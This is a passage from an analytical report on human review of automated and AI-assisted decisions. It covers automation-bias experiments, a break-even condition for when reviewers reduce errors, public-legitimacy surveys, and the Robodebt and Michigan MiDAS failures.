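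That share is high partly because the AI had eliminated so many other errors. Across the 8,000 diagnoses that clinicians made with AI, it misled them 132 times and corrected them 833 times. With its help, the clinicians did better than the AI alone, which was right in about 91 percent of cases. Even those without specialist training, who were right only 79 percent of the time on their own, reached 95.5 percent with the AI. This is an exception to the pattern in the meta-analyses, and the conditions were unusually good. The clinicians saw the patient's medical history next to the scan, along with the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, and had seen examples of its mistakes beforehand.

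The clinicians still had little idea of their own weakness. When the researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them. An office therefore can't detect automation bias in its reviewers by asking them.

### Overriding right advice

Reviewers can also do harm by trusting themselves too much. In an influential early experiment, Green and Chen (2019, *Disparate Interactions*) recruited 554 online workers to estimate how likely real criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again if a court released them. The researchers knew what each defendant had done after release. Each worker judged 25 defendants, and some also saw the prediction of a simple statistical model that used the defendant's age, alleged offence and record.

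| | Average score (1 is perfect) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Workers who saw the model's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Fewer than a quarter of the workers who saw the model's predictions outscored it. Workers who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse, and workers' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their cases. They raised the model's predicted risk in 30 percent of cases with Black defendants and 22 percent of cases with white defendants. They seem to have reacted mainly to features such as previous convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the model had already taken into account.

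The workers were not judges, and the model was primitive by today's standards, so the figures are weak evidence about a modern court. But professionals make a similar mistake, counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average.

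The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which made the estimates better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as if it were independent of their own reading. Suppose half of the patients in a group have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on one patient's image leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate a 70 percent chance. If their estimates came from separate evidence, the combined probability would be about 84 percent. But because both relied on the same shadow, the second estimate adds no information and the probability stays at about 70 percent.

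Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This would substitute the AI for the radiologist in some cases, with no human checking its decisions. One weakness is that they scored every diagnosis against the combined judgment of five specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. A radiologist who was right when the specialists were wrong would have scored worse.

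Reviewers can reject good advice and still be influenced by the bias in it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real participants who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how each had performed. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

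About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Although the researchers warned the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, they followed its recommendations as readily as others followed the fair AI's. Professionals without AI favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

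Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Their choices reflected their own preferences between men and women and between Germans and Italians as much with the AI as without it. So if a rule requires equal treatment across groups and people can override the software, somebody has to test the final decisions, not just the software.

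### When review reduces errors

Whether a reviewer helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Out of all decisions, the reviewer fixes a share *e·d* and spoils a share (1 − *e*)·*f*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*,

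and the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging the condition gives a break-even point: review helps only if the system's error rate is above *f* / (*d* + *f*).

A reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors and overturns 3 percent of correct outputs would reduce errors overall only if the software gets more than about 7 percent of claims wrong. This reviewer would cut a 20 percent error rate to 14.4 percent but raise a 5 percent error rate to 5.85 percent.

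| System's error rate | Error rate after review by this person | Share of correct outputs a reviewer may overturn before review does harm, if they catch 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 4.14% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.06% | 0.04% |

The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. When the benefits office's software gets 2 percent of 100,000 claims wrong, the reviewer can fix 800 of the 2,000 errors but will spoil 2,940 of the 98,000 correct decisions. To fix more decisions than they spoil, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than one correct decision in 120. If the software's error rate were 0.1 percent, the limit would be one in 2,500.

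The reviewer's ability to catch errors probably also declines. A better system's remaining errors are likely to be the difficult ones, and people who rarely find a mistake get out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to Bainbridge's 1983 *irony of automation*: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. People who trust a system more may also overturn fewer correct outputs, which helps. But if the rates of catching errors and overturning correct outputs both fall by half, the break-even point stays at 7 percent while the system's error rate falls further below it. In the extreme case, the reviewer approves everything, which does no harm, but still has to be paid.

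The experiments give some idea of realistic values. In the mammogram experiment, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated about 20 percent of the cases with wrong suggestions and incorrectly rated about 20 percent of the cases with right ones. Their overall error rate would have been about 38 percent, compared with 30 percent from accepting every suggestion. Very experienced radiologists would have reached about 29 percent. The clinicians reading knee scans did far better, giving the right diagnosis in about two thirds of the cases that the AI got wrong and the wrong one in only about 0.7 percent of the cases that it got right. At those rates, review would reduce errors for any system with an error rate above about 1 percent.

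So the condition still allows human review of good systems, but it requires an office to know the error rates of both its reviewers and its software. Very few rules on human oversight require this. Green has since proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output always replaces it with the right one, which is true of a yes-or-no decision but not of the amount of a payment. It also counts all errors equally. A reviewer who looks only at refusals corrects wrongful refusals and creates wrongful payments. With the same reviewer as before and a software error rate of 5 percent, this review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.43 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

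### What makes review work better

The most reliable way to make a reviewer useful is to give them information that the system lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses while the AI's predictions did not. The AI had never seen the histories, so they were new evidence, whereas its predictions came from the same image the radiologists were reading. In a benefits office, such evidence would come from a phone call to the claimant or a letter that the software cannot process. An official who sees only the fields that the software used has much less to contribute.

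A related approach is to divide the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. The office could have software calculate the income and an official decide whether the household is in hardship.

The office could also have the reviewer check only the claims that the software flags as uncertain. Suppose the software gets 5 percent of 100,000 claims wrong, but flags 10,000 claims in which its error rate is 25 percent. The reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors and overturns 3 percent of correct outputs would fix 1,000 errors in the flagged claims and create 225. In the other 90,000 claims, the same reviewer would fix another 1,000 but create 2,625. Reviewing only the flagged claims reduces the total from 5,000 errors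 to 4,225, whereas reviewing everything raises it to 5,850. This depends on the software flagging claims where errors are more common, which the office would have to test separately.

Hiding the software's answer may be better in uncertain cases. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis where it was more likely to mislead than to correct would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 percent. They calculated this by recombining the clinicians' existing answers, not by running a new experiment. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that withholding predictions helped when the human was better than the system, but that showing all of them was preferable when the system was better.

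Reviewers can also form their own judgment before they see the system's. People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it first, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. If reviewers record their own answer first, the office can also compare their answers before and after they see the system's, and calculate how often it corrects or misleads each reviewer. But officials then have to decide every claim from scratch, which takes time that offices usually bought the software to save. Answering first is also not a complete remedy. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists assessed cases without AI before assessing them with it, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

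Checking takes effort, so reviewers need time for it. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the software's recommendations influenced the quality of their decisions. Speed is not always a bad sign. The clinicians reading knee scans were more accurate with AI, although they spent an average of 9.4 seconds on each scan, compared with 14 seconds without it. But an official with five minutes per claim may be unable to check anything outside the file. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to notice fatigue.

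The evidence on warnings is less encouraging. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested a message telling people that the AI could be wrong. In one of their experiments the message helped somewhat, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked unaided. Reviewers learn from such a warning that errors exist, but not where. Examples of the system's typical mistakes, like those given to the knee clinicians, are probably more useful.

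Feedback may be more useful still. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring the results of decisions. This seems sensible given how badly people judge their own accuracy, but the experiment did not test it. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, found that those reviews also mostly recommended remedies without evaluating whether they worked. It mentions one exception in the primary research, an experiment on *cognitive forcing*, or designing software to make people think before they accept its answer.

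The results for explanations are mixed. Showing people why the AI recommended something made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI explained its answer. The results may differ because language models produce better explanations, or because the experiments differed in other ways. The 2026 result does not show that explanations help a reviewer outperform the AI.

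None of these measures helps a reviewer who is not free to disagree. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, points out that clinicians cannot supervise a system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge it. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with that view might catch arithmetic mistakes but would probably let through a discriminatory rule the employer had chosen.

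### Rare failures and answerability

Researchers include many AI errors in these experiments so that they can measure how often reviewers catch them. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, and in half of the scans the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. If a system makes one error in 1,000 cases, an official who signs 90 decisions a day will see an error about every 11 working days. At that rate, an experiment as large as the knee study, with 8,000 diagnoses, would contain about eight errors, which is far too few to measure how many of them reviewers catch.

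Reviewers in real offices may well be less alert than participants who know researchers are testing them and see a mistake every few minutes. Override rates in agencies reflect workload and management as well as reviewers' judgment.

Laboratory tasks may also miss how well human reviewers notice faults that recur across cases, because most experiments score each case separately. Suppose a software update makes the benefits system refuse everyone who was paid in a foreign currency. An official might overlook the first few refusals, become suspicious at the tenth and get the system switched off, which would save thousands of later claimants from the same error. In an experiment with 25 unrelated cases, this official would get a poor score. A supervisor who examines random samples might notice the fault just as quickly and for less money, but none of these experiments compares the two.

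Most of these experiments also measure accuracy, although the real decisions involve other goals too. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that courts and agencies have to balance reducing risk against other goals. If a risk score makes a judge give more weight to risk and less to a defendant's liberty, the judge could make better predictions but worse decisions.

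The experiments provide even less evidence about accountability for the result. The online workers who judged defendants could earn a bonus of up to $2 and never had to face any of them. A judge who has to give reasons in open court might be more careful, or might follow the score more closely because doing so is easier to defend. Measures of accuracy also leave out the value to a claimant of having a particular official who must explain a refusal and can reverse it. An official who fails the break-even condition should probably stop correcting individual claims, but might still be the right person to receive complaints.

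## Whether the public accepts the exchange

An official who makes decisions slightly worse might still be worth keeping if people would not accept software that decides alone. Claimants who think a procedure is unfair may be less willing to cooperate, and governments that expect protest may not adopt good software. Researchers usually study what people accept by describing a decision to them and asking how fair or legitimate it seems. Good test scores could be enough to persuade people who care mainly about results, but they will not be enough for people with *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human decisions even where software does at least as well.

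### Political decisions

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, surveyed 572 people in Germany, who were better educated than average. All of them read about the EU's annual budget of €160 billion and saw the same chart of how it was spent, but were given different accounts of who had decided. In one, politicians decided. In another, an AI drafted the budget and politicians could change it. In the third, the AI decided alone. Respondents then rated on five-point scales whether people like them could influence the decision (input legitimacy), whether the process was fair, whether it would achieve the EU's goals, and whether they accepted the result.

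The AI alone scored about 0.5 points lower than the politicians on influence, 0.35 lower on both fairness and acceptance, and 0.2 lower on achieving goals, although the budget was identical. Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to do better than the politicians on achieving goals. When politicians could change the AI's draft, only the influence rating fell clearly, by 0.26 points. These effects are modest, and even the politicians scored only 1.9 out of 5 on influence.

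The AI in the third version did not act entirely alone, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that people want a human decider. Respondents read that the European Court of Auditors would audit its budget and that the Commission's president and budget commissioner would sign it, which is roughly what a supporter of partial substitution would propose. They probably disliked the lack of an elected parliament with the power to change the budget, which is a reasonable objection when the decision is a choice between values.

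In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans about a decision on where to build wind turbines. Either an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a regional authority made the final decision in both cases. The council scored 0.23 points higher on influence on a five-point scale. They found no detectable difference in fairness, achievement of goals or acceptance, and the estimates were precise enough to make a difference of more than 0.2 points unlikely. Lünich and colleagues point out that the gap in influence may have little to do with AI, since a council visibly invites citizens to take part.

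Respondents' opinions of wind power mattered much more. Acceptance of the decision was 0.88 points higher for each additional point of support for wind power. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people mostly judged the decision by whether they wanted turbines. The study had no version in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the AI was acceptable because the authority made the final decision.

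### A judge who barely looks

In court cases, people seem to find the use of AI fairer when a human has the final word. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to rate rulings on sentences, bail and arbitration. Some rulings came from a human alone, some from an algorithm alone, and the rest from a human who had reviewed what an algorithm recommended. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer applied minimal scrutiny. In an experiment with 264 participants, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair, and rated a human working with AI much like a human alone.

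A judge who barely looks at a recommendation will not correct many errors, so the public may be satisfied by review that does little or nothing for accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore see a risk of humanwashing.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, compared four degrees of human involvement in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants thought procedures with a lot of human involvement were the fairest and full automation the least fair. These judgments depended partly on beliefs about accuracy, so published evidence that the software makes fewer errors might shift them.

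### Reasons instead of a signature

The best evidence that an output requirement can make up for a missing human comes from *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024). The study used 4,250 participants, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. They were shown official decisions on an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a child's daycare place and admission to a master's programme. Half saw notices with an official's signature, and the other half saw unsigned notices stating that the decision was fully automated.

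The notices also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, and some said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, which Henning and Langenbach treat as a placebo. Others stated the general criteria, and the most detailed ones applied the criteria to the case, either by giving the cause, for example that the chosen daycare centres had no free places, or by saying what would have changed the result, such as applying to centres further away. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the ratings.

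The table shows their estimates, controlling for demographics, as differences from a signed notice without reasons.

| Reasons in the notice | Signed by an official | Fully automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| Cause in this case | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

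Reasons specific to the case reduced the gap by about two thirds. Participants also rated an automated decision with such reasons higher than a signed decision that gave no reasons or only general criteria. In a benefits office, a notice might state that the claimant's income in March was €1,260 and the ceiling is €1,200. If the office can either add that sentence or keep the signature, these results favour adding the sentence.

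With individual reasons, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant for the asylum seeker's request or for university admission, but for daycare places it was still between 0.26 and 0.36 points. All three cases had fairly clear criteria, and Henning and Langenbach leave open whether reasons would work as well for contested or discretionary decisions, where a signature may matter more. They also note that some legal systems exempt automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, citing a provision of the German Administrative Procedure Act, though on their evidence these are the decisions that would gain most from reasons.

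### Process and result varied separately

In all these experiments, the researchers kept the result the same while changing who decided. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, also changed the result. They asked people to rate short descriptions of companies' algorithmic decisions, varying how important the decision was, which data the algorithm used, what safeguards applied and whether the result was good or bad.

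Decisions with good outcomes seemed more legitimate than decisions with bad ones. Many common safeguards, such as notices and impact statements, did not increase legitimacy in general, though more robust ones, such as an appeal process, could help. This favours outcomes over paperwork, but an appeal is also a chance to have someone review the decision. People the software wrongly refuses get a bad outcome, so a good average result may not make the office seem much more legitimate to them.

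In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin found that mistakes in public policy decisions reduced legitimacy more when a human made them than when an algorithm did. Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite. They suggest that people may have a lingering trust in technology, which would help a government that automates. But both studies asked people to judge written descriptions of decisions, and someone who has lost a payment may be less forgiving of the software.

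### Paying for a say

*Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) tested whether people value a democratic procedure when showing it costs them money, which is harder than saying so in a survey. This is the tax experiment that Engel later cited in discussing input and output legitimacy. The 98 participants, mostly students at the University of Trento in Italy, could each earn 100 units of experimental money by moving sliders on a screen, and were then supposed to pay a tax of 30. Nobody checked, and there was no penalty for paying less or nothing.

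The tax went to one or more of ten public bodies, including the Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the tax police. Participants marked the ones they found acceptable and guessed which three would be the most popular. By default, a random draw chose the recipient. Three alternative rules used participants' approvals instead. One gave everything to the most popular body, another divided the money among the top three, and the third gave every body a share in proportion to its support. Participants stated how much they would pay to replace the random draw with each alternative, and how much tax they would pay under each of the four rules.

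| How the recipient is chosen | Average offer to escape the random draw | Average tax paid (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | – | 4.3 |
| Most popular body takes all | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Top three share | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Shares in proportion to support | 4.9 | 11.5 |

Having a say therefore at least roughly doubled the tax people paid. But participants offered more for a say if they approved of the bodies they expected to win, by about 1.4 units for each such body. Someone who approved of none would have offered about 1.1 units, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Engel and colleagues conclude that people mostly wanted influence so that they could send the money somewhere acceptable.

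A pilot study supports this reading. Its default recipient was the Red Cross, the most popular recipient in an earlier survey, and Engel and colleagues report that this popularity masked the effects of the voting rules. People seem to value a vote less when they already expect a result they like.

Engel and colleagues also report a small independent effect of participation on tax payments. Their main evidence is that the differences between the rules did not change at all when they controlled for how many of the expected winners a participant approved of. This control could not have changed them, because every participant chose a tax under all four rules, and a fixed characteristic of the participant can't explain differences between the rules. Controlling for age and gender also left them unchanged.

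A better test is whether a vote raises taxes less for people who find few of the recipients acceptable. Engel and colleagues found no clear sign that it does, which is some evidence that people value a say for its own sake. But 98 participants, out of a planned 134, are too few to settle the matter.

The experiment is at best suggestive about automation because it compared a vote with a lottery, and a lottery is a poor stand-in for accurate software. A benefits office could test this more directly by telling claimants the error rates of automated and human decisions, then letting them choose between a quick automated decision and a slower one by an official.

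### Task, stakes or wording

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because many of them measure different things. When Starke and Lünich asked whether citizens could influence the budget, the AI's lower score partly reflected an accurate reading of the text. On the separate question of whether the budget was acceptable, respondents rated an AI draft that politicians could change as highly as a budget made by politicians.

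The type of task probably explains part of the rest. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. People plausibly accept software more readily for applying a known rule than for dividing up a budget. But university admissions is also one of the cases where Henning and Langenbach found a gap when the notice gave no reasons, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

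The evidence on whether higher stakes change public acceptance is weak. Lünich and colleagues presented wind power to half of their respondents as a matter of national security, quoting a German minister who called energy a weapon. The framing did not detectably change how legitimate the AI-supported procedure seemed compared with the council. But they ran the survey in the summer of 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when many respondents already saw energy as a security issue. Some earlier studies found that people prefer algorithms for high-impact decisions, while others found that they turn to humans when the risk is high.

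Wording has a large effect on acceptance. Lünich and colleagues mention a representative survey in which only about 15 percent of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions, yet their own respondents hardly distinguished between the AI and the council after reading about a specific case. This may be partly because an authority had the final say in that case. Henning and Langenbach's placebo is clearer evidence, because it added no information and still raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Individual reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions by about 1.2 points, twice the original gap between human and machine, but this effect is not only due to wording, since a claimant can check the reasons and act on them.

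Researchers have studied the exchange itself less than its parts. Starke and Lünich told respondents that the AI would calculate the "optimal" distribution, but not how well it had performed before. Henning and Langenbach varied the signature and the reasons, but not the error rate. To test the exchange directly, researchers could tell people, for example, that officials get 5 percent of claims wrong and tested software gets 2 percent wrong, say who tested the software, and ask which they would accept.

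### Acceptance and justification

Engel distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which means that people regard a government's acts as legitimate, from prescriptive legitimacy, which means that they have a duty to obey. These experiments measure only the first. If 90 percent of Germans thought it fair for software to decide alone on hardship waivers, section 35a would still forbid it. That level of support could be a good reason to change the section, but parliament would have to make the change, within the limits of the constitution. An unpopular procedure may also be lawful and well justified.

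Acceptance is also a poor guide to quality, because people can approve of a procedure for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Software that refuses everyone from three postcodes could state in each notice that the claimant's income is above the ceiling. The refusals would probably seem much fairer, even though income was not the reason for any of them.

Averages can hide disagreement among the people affected. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely for white and for conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. An office that adopts a brief human review because most people are content with it could overlook a group with good reasons for doubt. Majority approval is also not an answer to someone who is wrongly refused and asks why this office may decide for them.

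People's stated views on legitimacy may not predict their behavior. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* studied participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. Taking part lastingly improved people's view of the government's legitimacy but had no overall effect on whether they paid their taxes. Supporters of the governing party became more willing to pay, while others became less willing. A government that wants to know whether people will accept automated decisions should therefore also track how many appeal, stop applying or ask for an official.

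## Government systems that failed with and without human sign-off

People in experiments and surveys rarely lose anything when the software is wrong. Official inquiries and court records document what happened when governments used software on real claimants for years. The four systems compared here gave humans different roles. In Australia and Michigan, software issued debts and fraud findings that nobody had checked. In the Netherlands, officials handled the files that software had flagged, and in Poland, clerks could overrule the software's choice.

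### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had earned more than they told the benefits agency and to reclaim the difference. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated it, and the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reproduces the commission's overview. The process had five steps:

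1. The Department of Human Services obtained the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and compared it with what the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights.
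4. Where this averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the software recorded a debt, sometimes with a 10 percent penalty.
5. The department took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The software averages the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (a simplified rate), the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and records a debt of A$2,600, even though the person owes nothing.

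The software did this division correctly, but the Social Security Act tied benefits to what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so the debts were unlawful. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts them at A$1.763 billion at least, against about 433,000 people. Of those people, 381,000 had already lost about A$751 million. The court declared a debt invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person's income was steady.

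Many people concluded that the robodebt scheme had lacked human involvement. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, a lawyer said the report's key message was that "there should have been a human in the loop".

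Staff did the work by hand in Robodebt's first year. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department investigated 100,000 discrepancies in this phase, using the approach it was designing the software to follow. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts this manual programme as part of Robodebt.

Before 2015, officials protected people mainly by gathering evidence. Each year they picked about 20,000 of the riskiest out of 300,000 discrepancies, checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department stopped using its power to get records from employers and left recipients to find the evidence themselves. Some had to reconstruct their earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only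 six months. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the old number. It could hardly have investigated that many cases properly, so the expected savings depended on skipping proper investigations.

The department also made it hard to complain. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had used the online system, 99,404 in total, had debts based on averaging. The notices did not explain the calculation.

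### An accuracy check that missed the law

Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined the debts in early 2017 and was satisfied that they were accurate. He reasoned that the software calculated debts correctly if people entered their income properly, and that the other debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it decided. Critics had pointed out that about 20 percent of people who made contact turned out to owe nothing. Glenn did not accept that this was an error rate, because the earlier manual process had produced a similar figure.

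The Ombudsman's standard measured whether the software followed its own rule, which it mostly did. By that standard, the A$2,600 debt in the example is accurate, because the department had only the annual total. A better output requirement would have compared the debts with what people actually earned each fortnight. The department could have used its legal powers to obtain pay records for 200 randomly chosen debts. If a quarter of all debts were too high, this sample would have revealed about 50 overstated debts, with a tiny fraction of the work of 783,000 reviews. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence against output requirements in general, though it is a good reason not to judge accuracy only by the data an agency already has.

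Officials also misled the Ombudsman about the law. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for that advice, senior officials handed it over but falsely said the scheme had since changed to address the concern. The Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed averaging in August 2017 after a pause. An outside examiner who relies on an agency for documents can therefore be misled about the law as well as about error rates.

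The debts became a public scandal in December 2016, when newspapers and social media filled with accounts of plainly wrong debts. Social security tribunals had also rejected averaging in numerous cases. Beach (2026) notes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government carried on anyway. An appeal could cancel one person's debt without affecting the rule that produced everyone else's. A summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, lists the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the office coordinating government legal services among the checks that failed to hinder the scheme. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation.

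Robodebt formally had accountable deciders. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, took the proposal to a Cabinet committee, which approved it in March 2015. The proposal falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change, and it did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why earlier advice that new legislation was needed had disappeared.

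Consequences for individuals came late and were mostly mild. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Two former department heads accounted for 25 of the breaches, but the commission could not sanction them because they had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred. One had misled another department while officials prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because a criminal court could not have used their key admissions. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

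Public money covered most of the cost. The government agreed to refund the money it had taken, paid A$112 million in a first settlement in 2021, and must pay up to A$548.5 million more under the settlement that Beach approved in June 2026. In 2021 the court had seen little evidence that ministers or officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The second settlement became possible after the Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. This settlement covers a claim that officials knowingly or recklessly abused their office, but no court has decided that claim because the parties settled.

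### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how it worked. The software compared claimants' records with data from employers and other sources. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The software issued a finding of fraud if the claimant did not respond within ten days or if an answer met its criteria. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

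MiDAS spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. Unlike Robodebt, it also classified people as dishonest when it found a discrepancy or they didn't respond. The agency posted many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, so claimants who didn't respond often hadn't seen the questions.

In 2017 the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

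| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Not fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The software alone therefore wrongly accused people in about 34,000 cases. When a human was involved, nearly half of the findings were still wrong, or almost 10,000 cases. Human involvement may have helped, but the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways, for instance if staff mostly handled those with stronger evidence. The review covered only accusations, so it doesn't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed.

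The failure came to light as claimants appealed and lawyers noticed the same pattern across cases. In 2015, several claimants and a trade union sued in federal court, and the agency stopped issuing fraud findings by software alone. The state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

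Under MiDAS, the agency could impose a fraud penalty without anyone in authority first finding that the claimant had acted intentionally, and no error limit applied to the accusations. The error rate was 85 percent, so a random check of just 20 automated findings would have exposed the problem almost at once, because about 17 of them would have been wrong.

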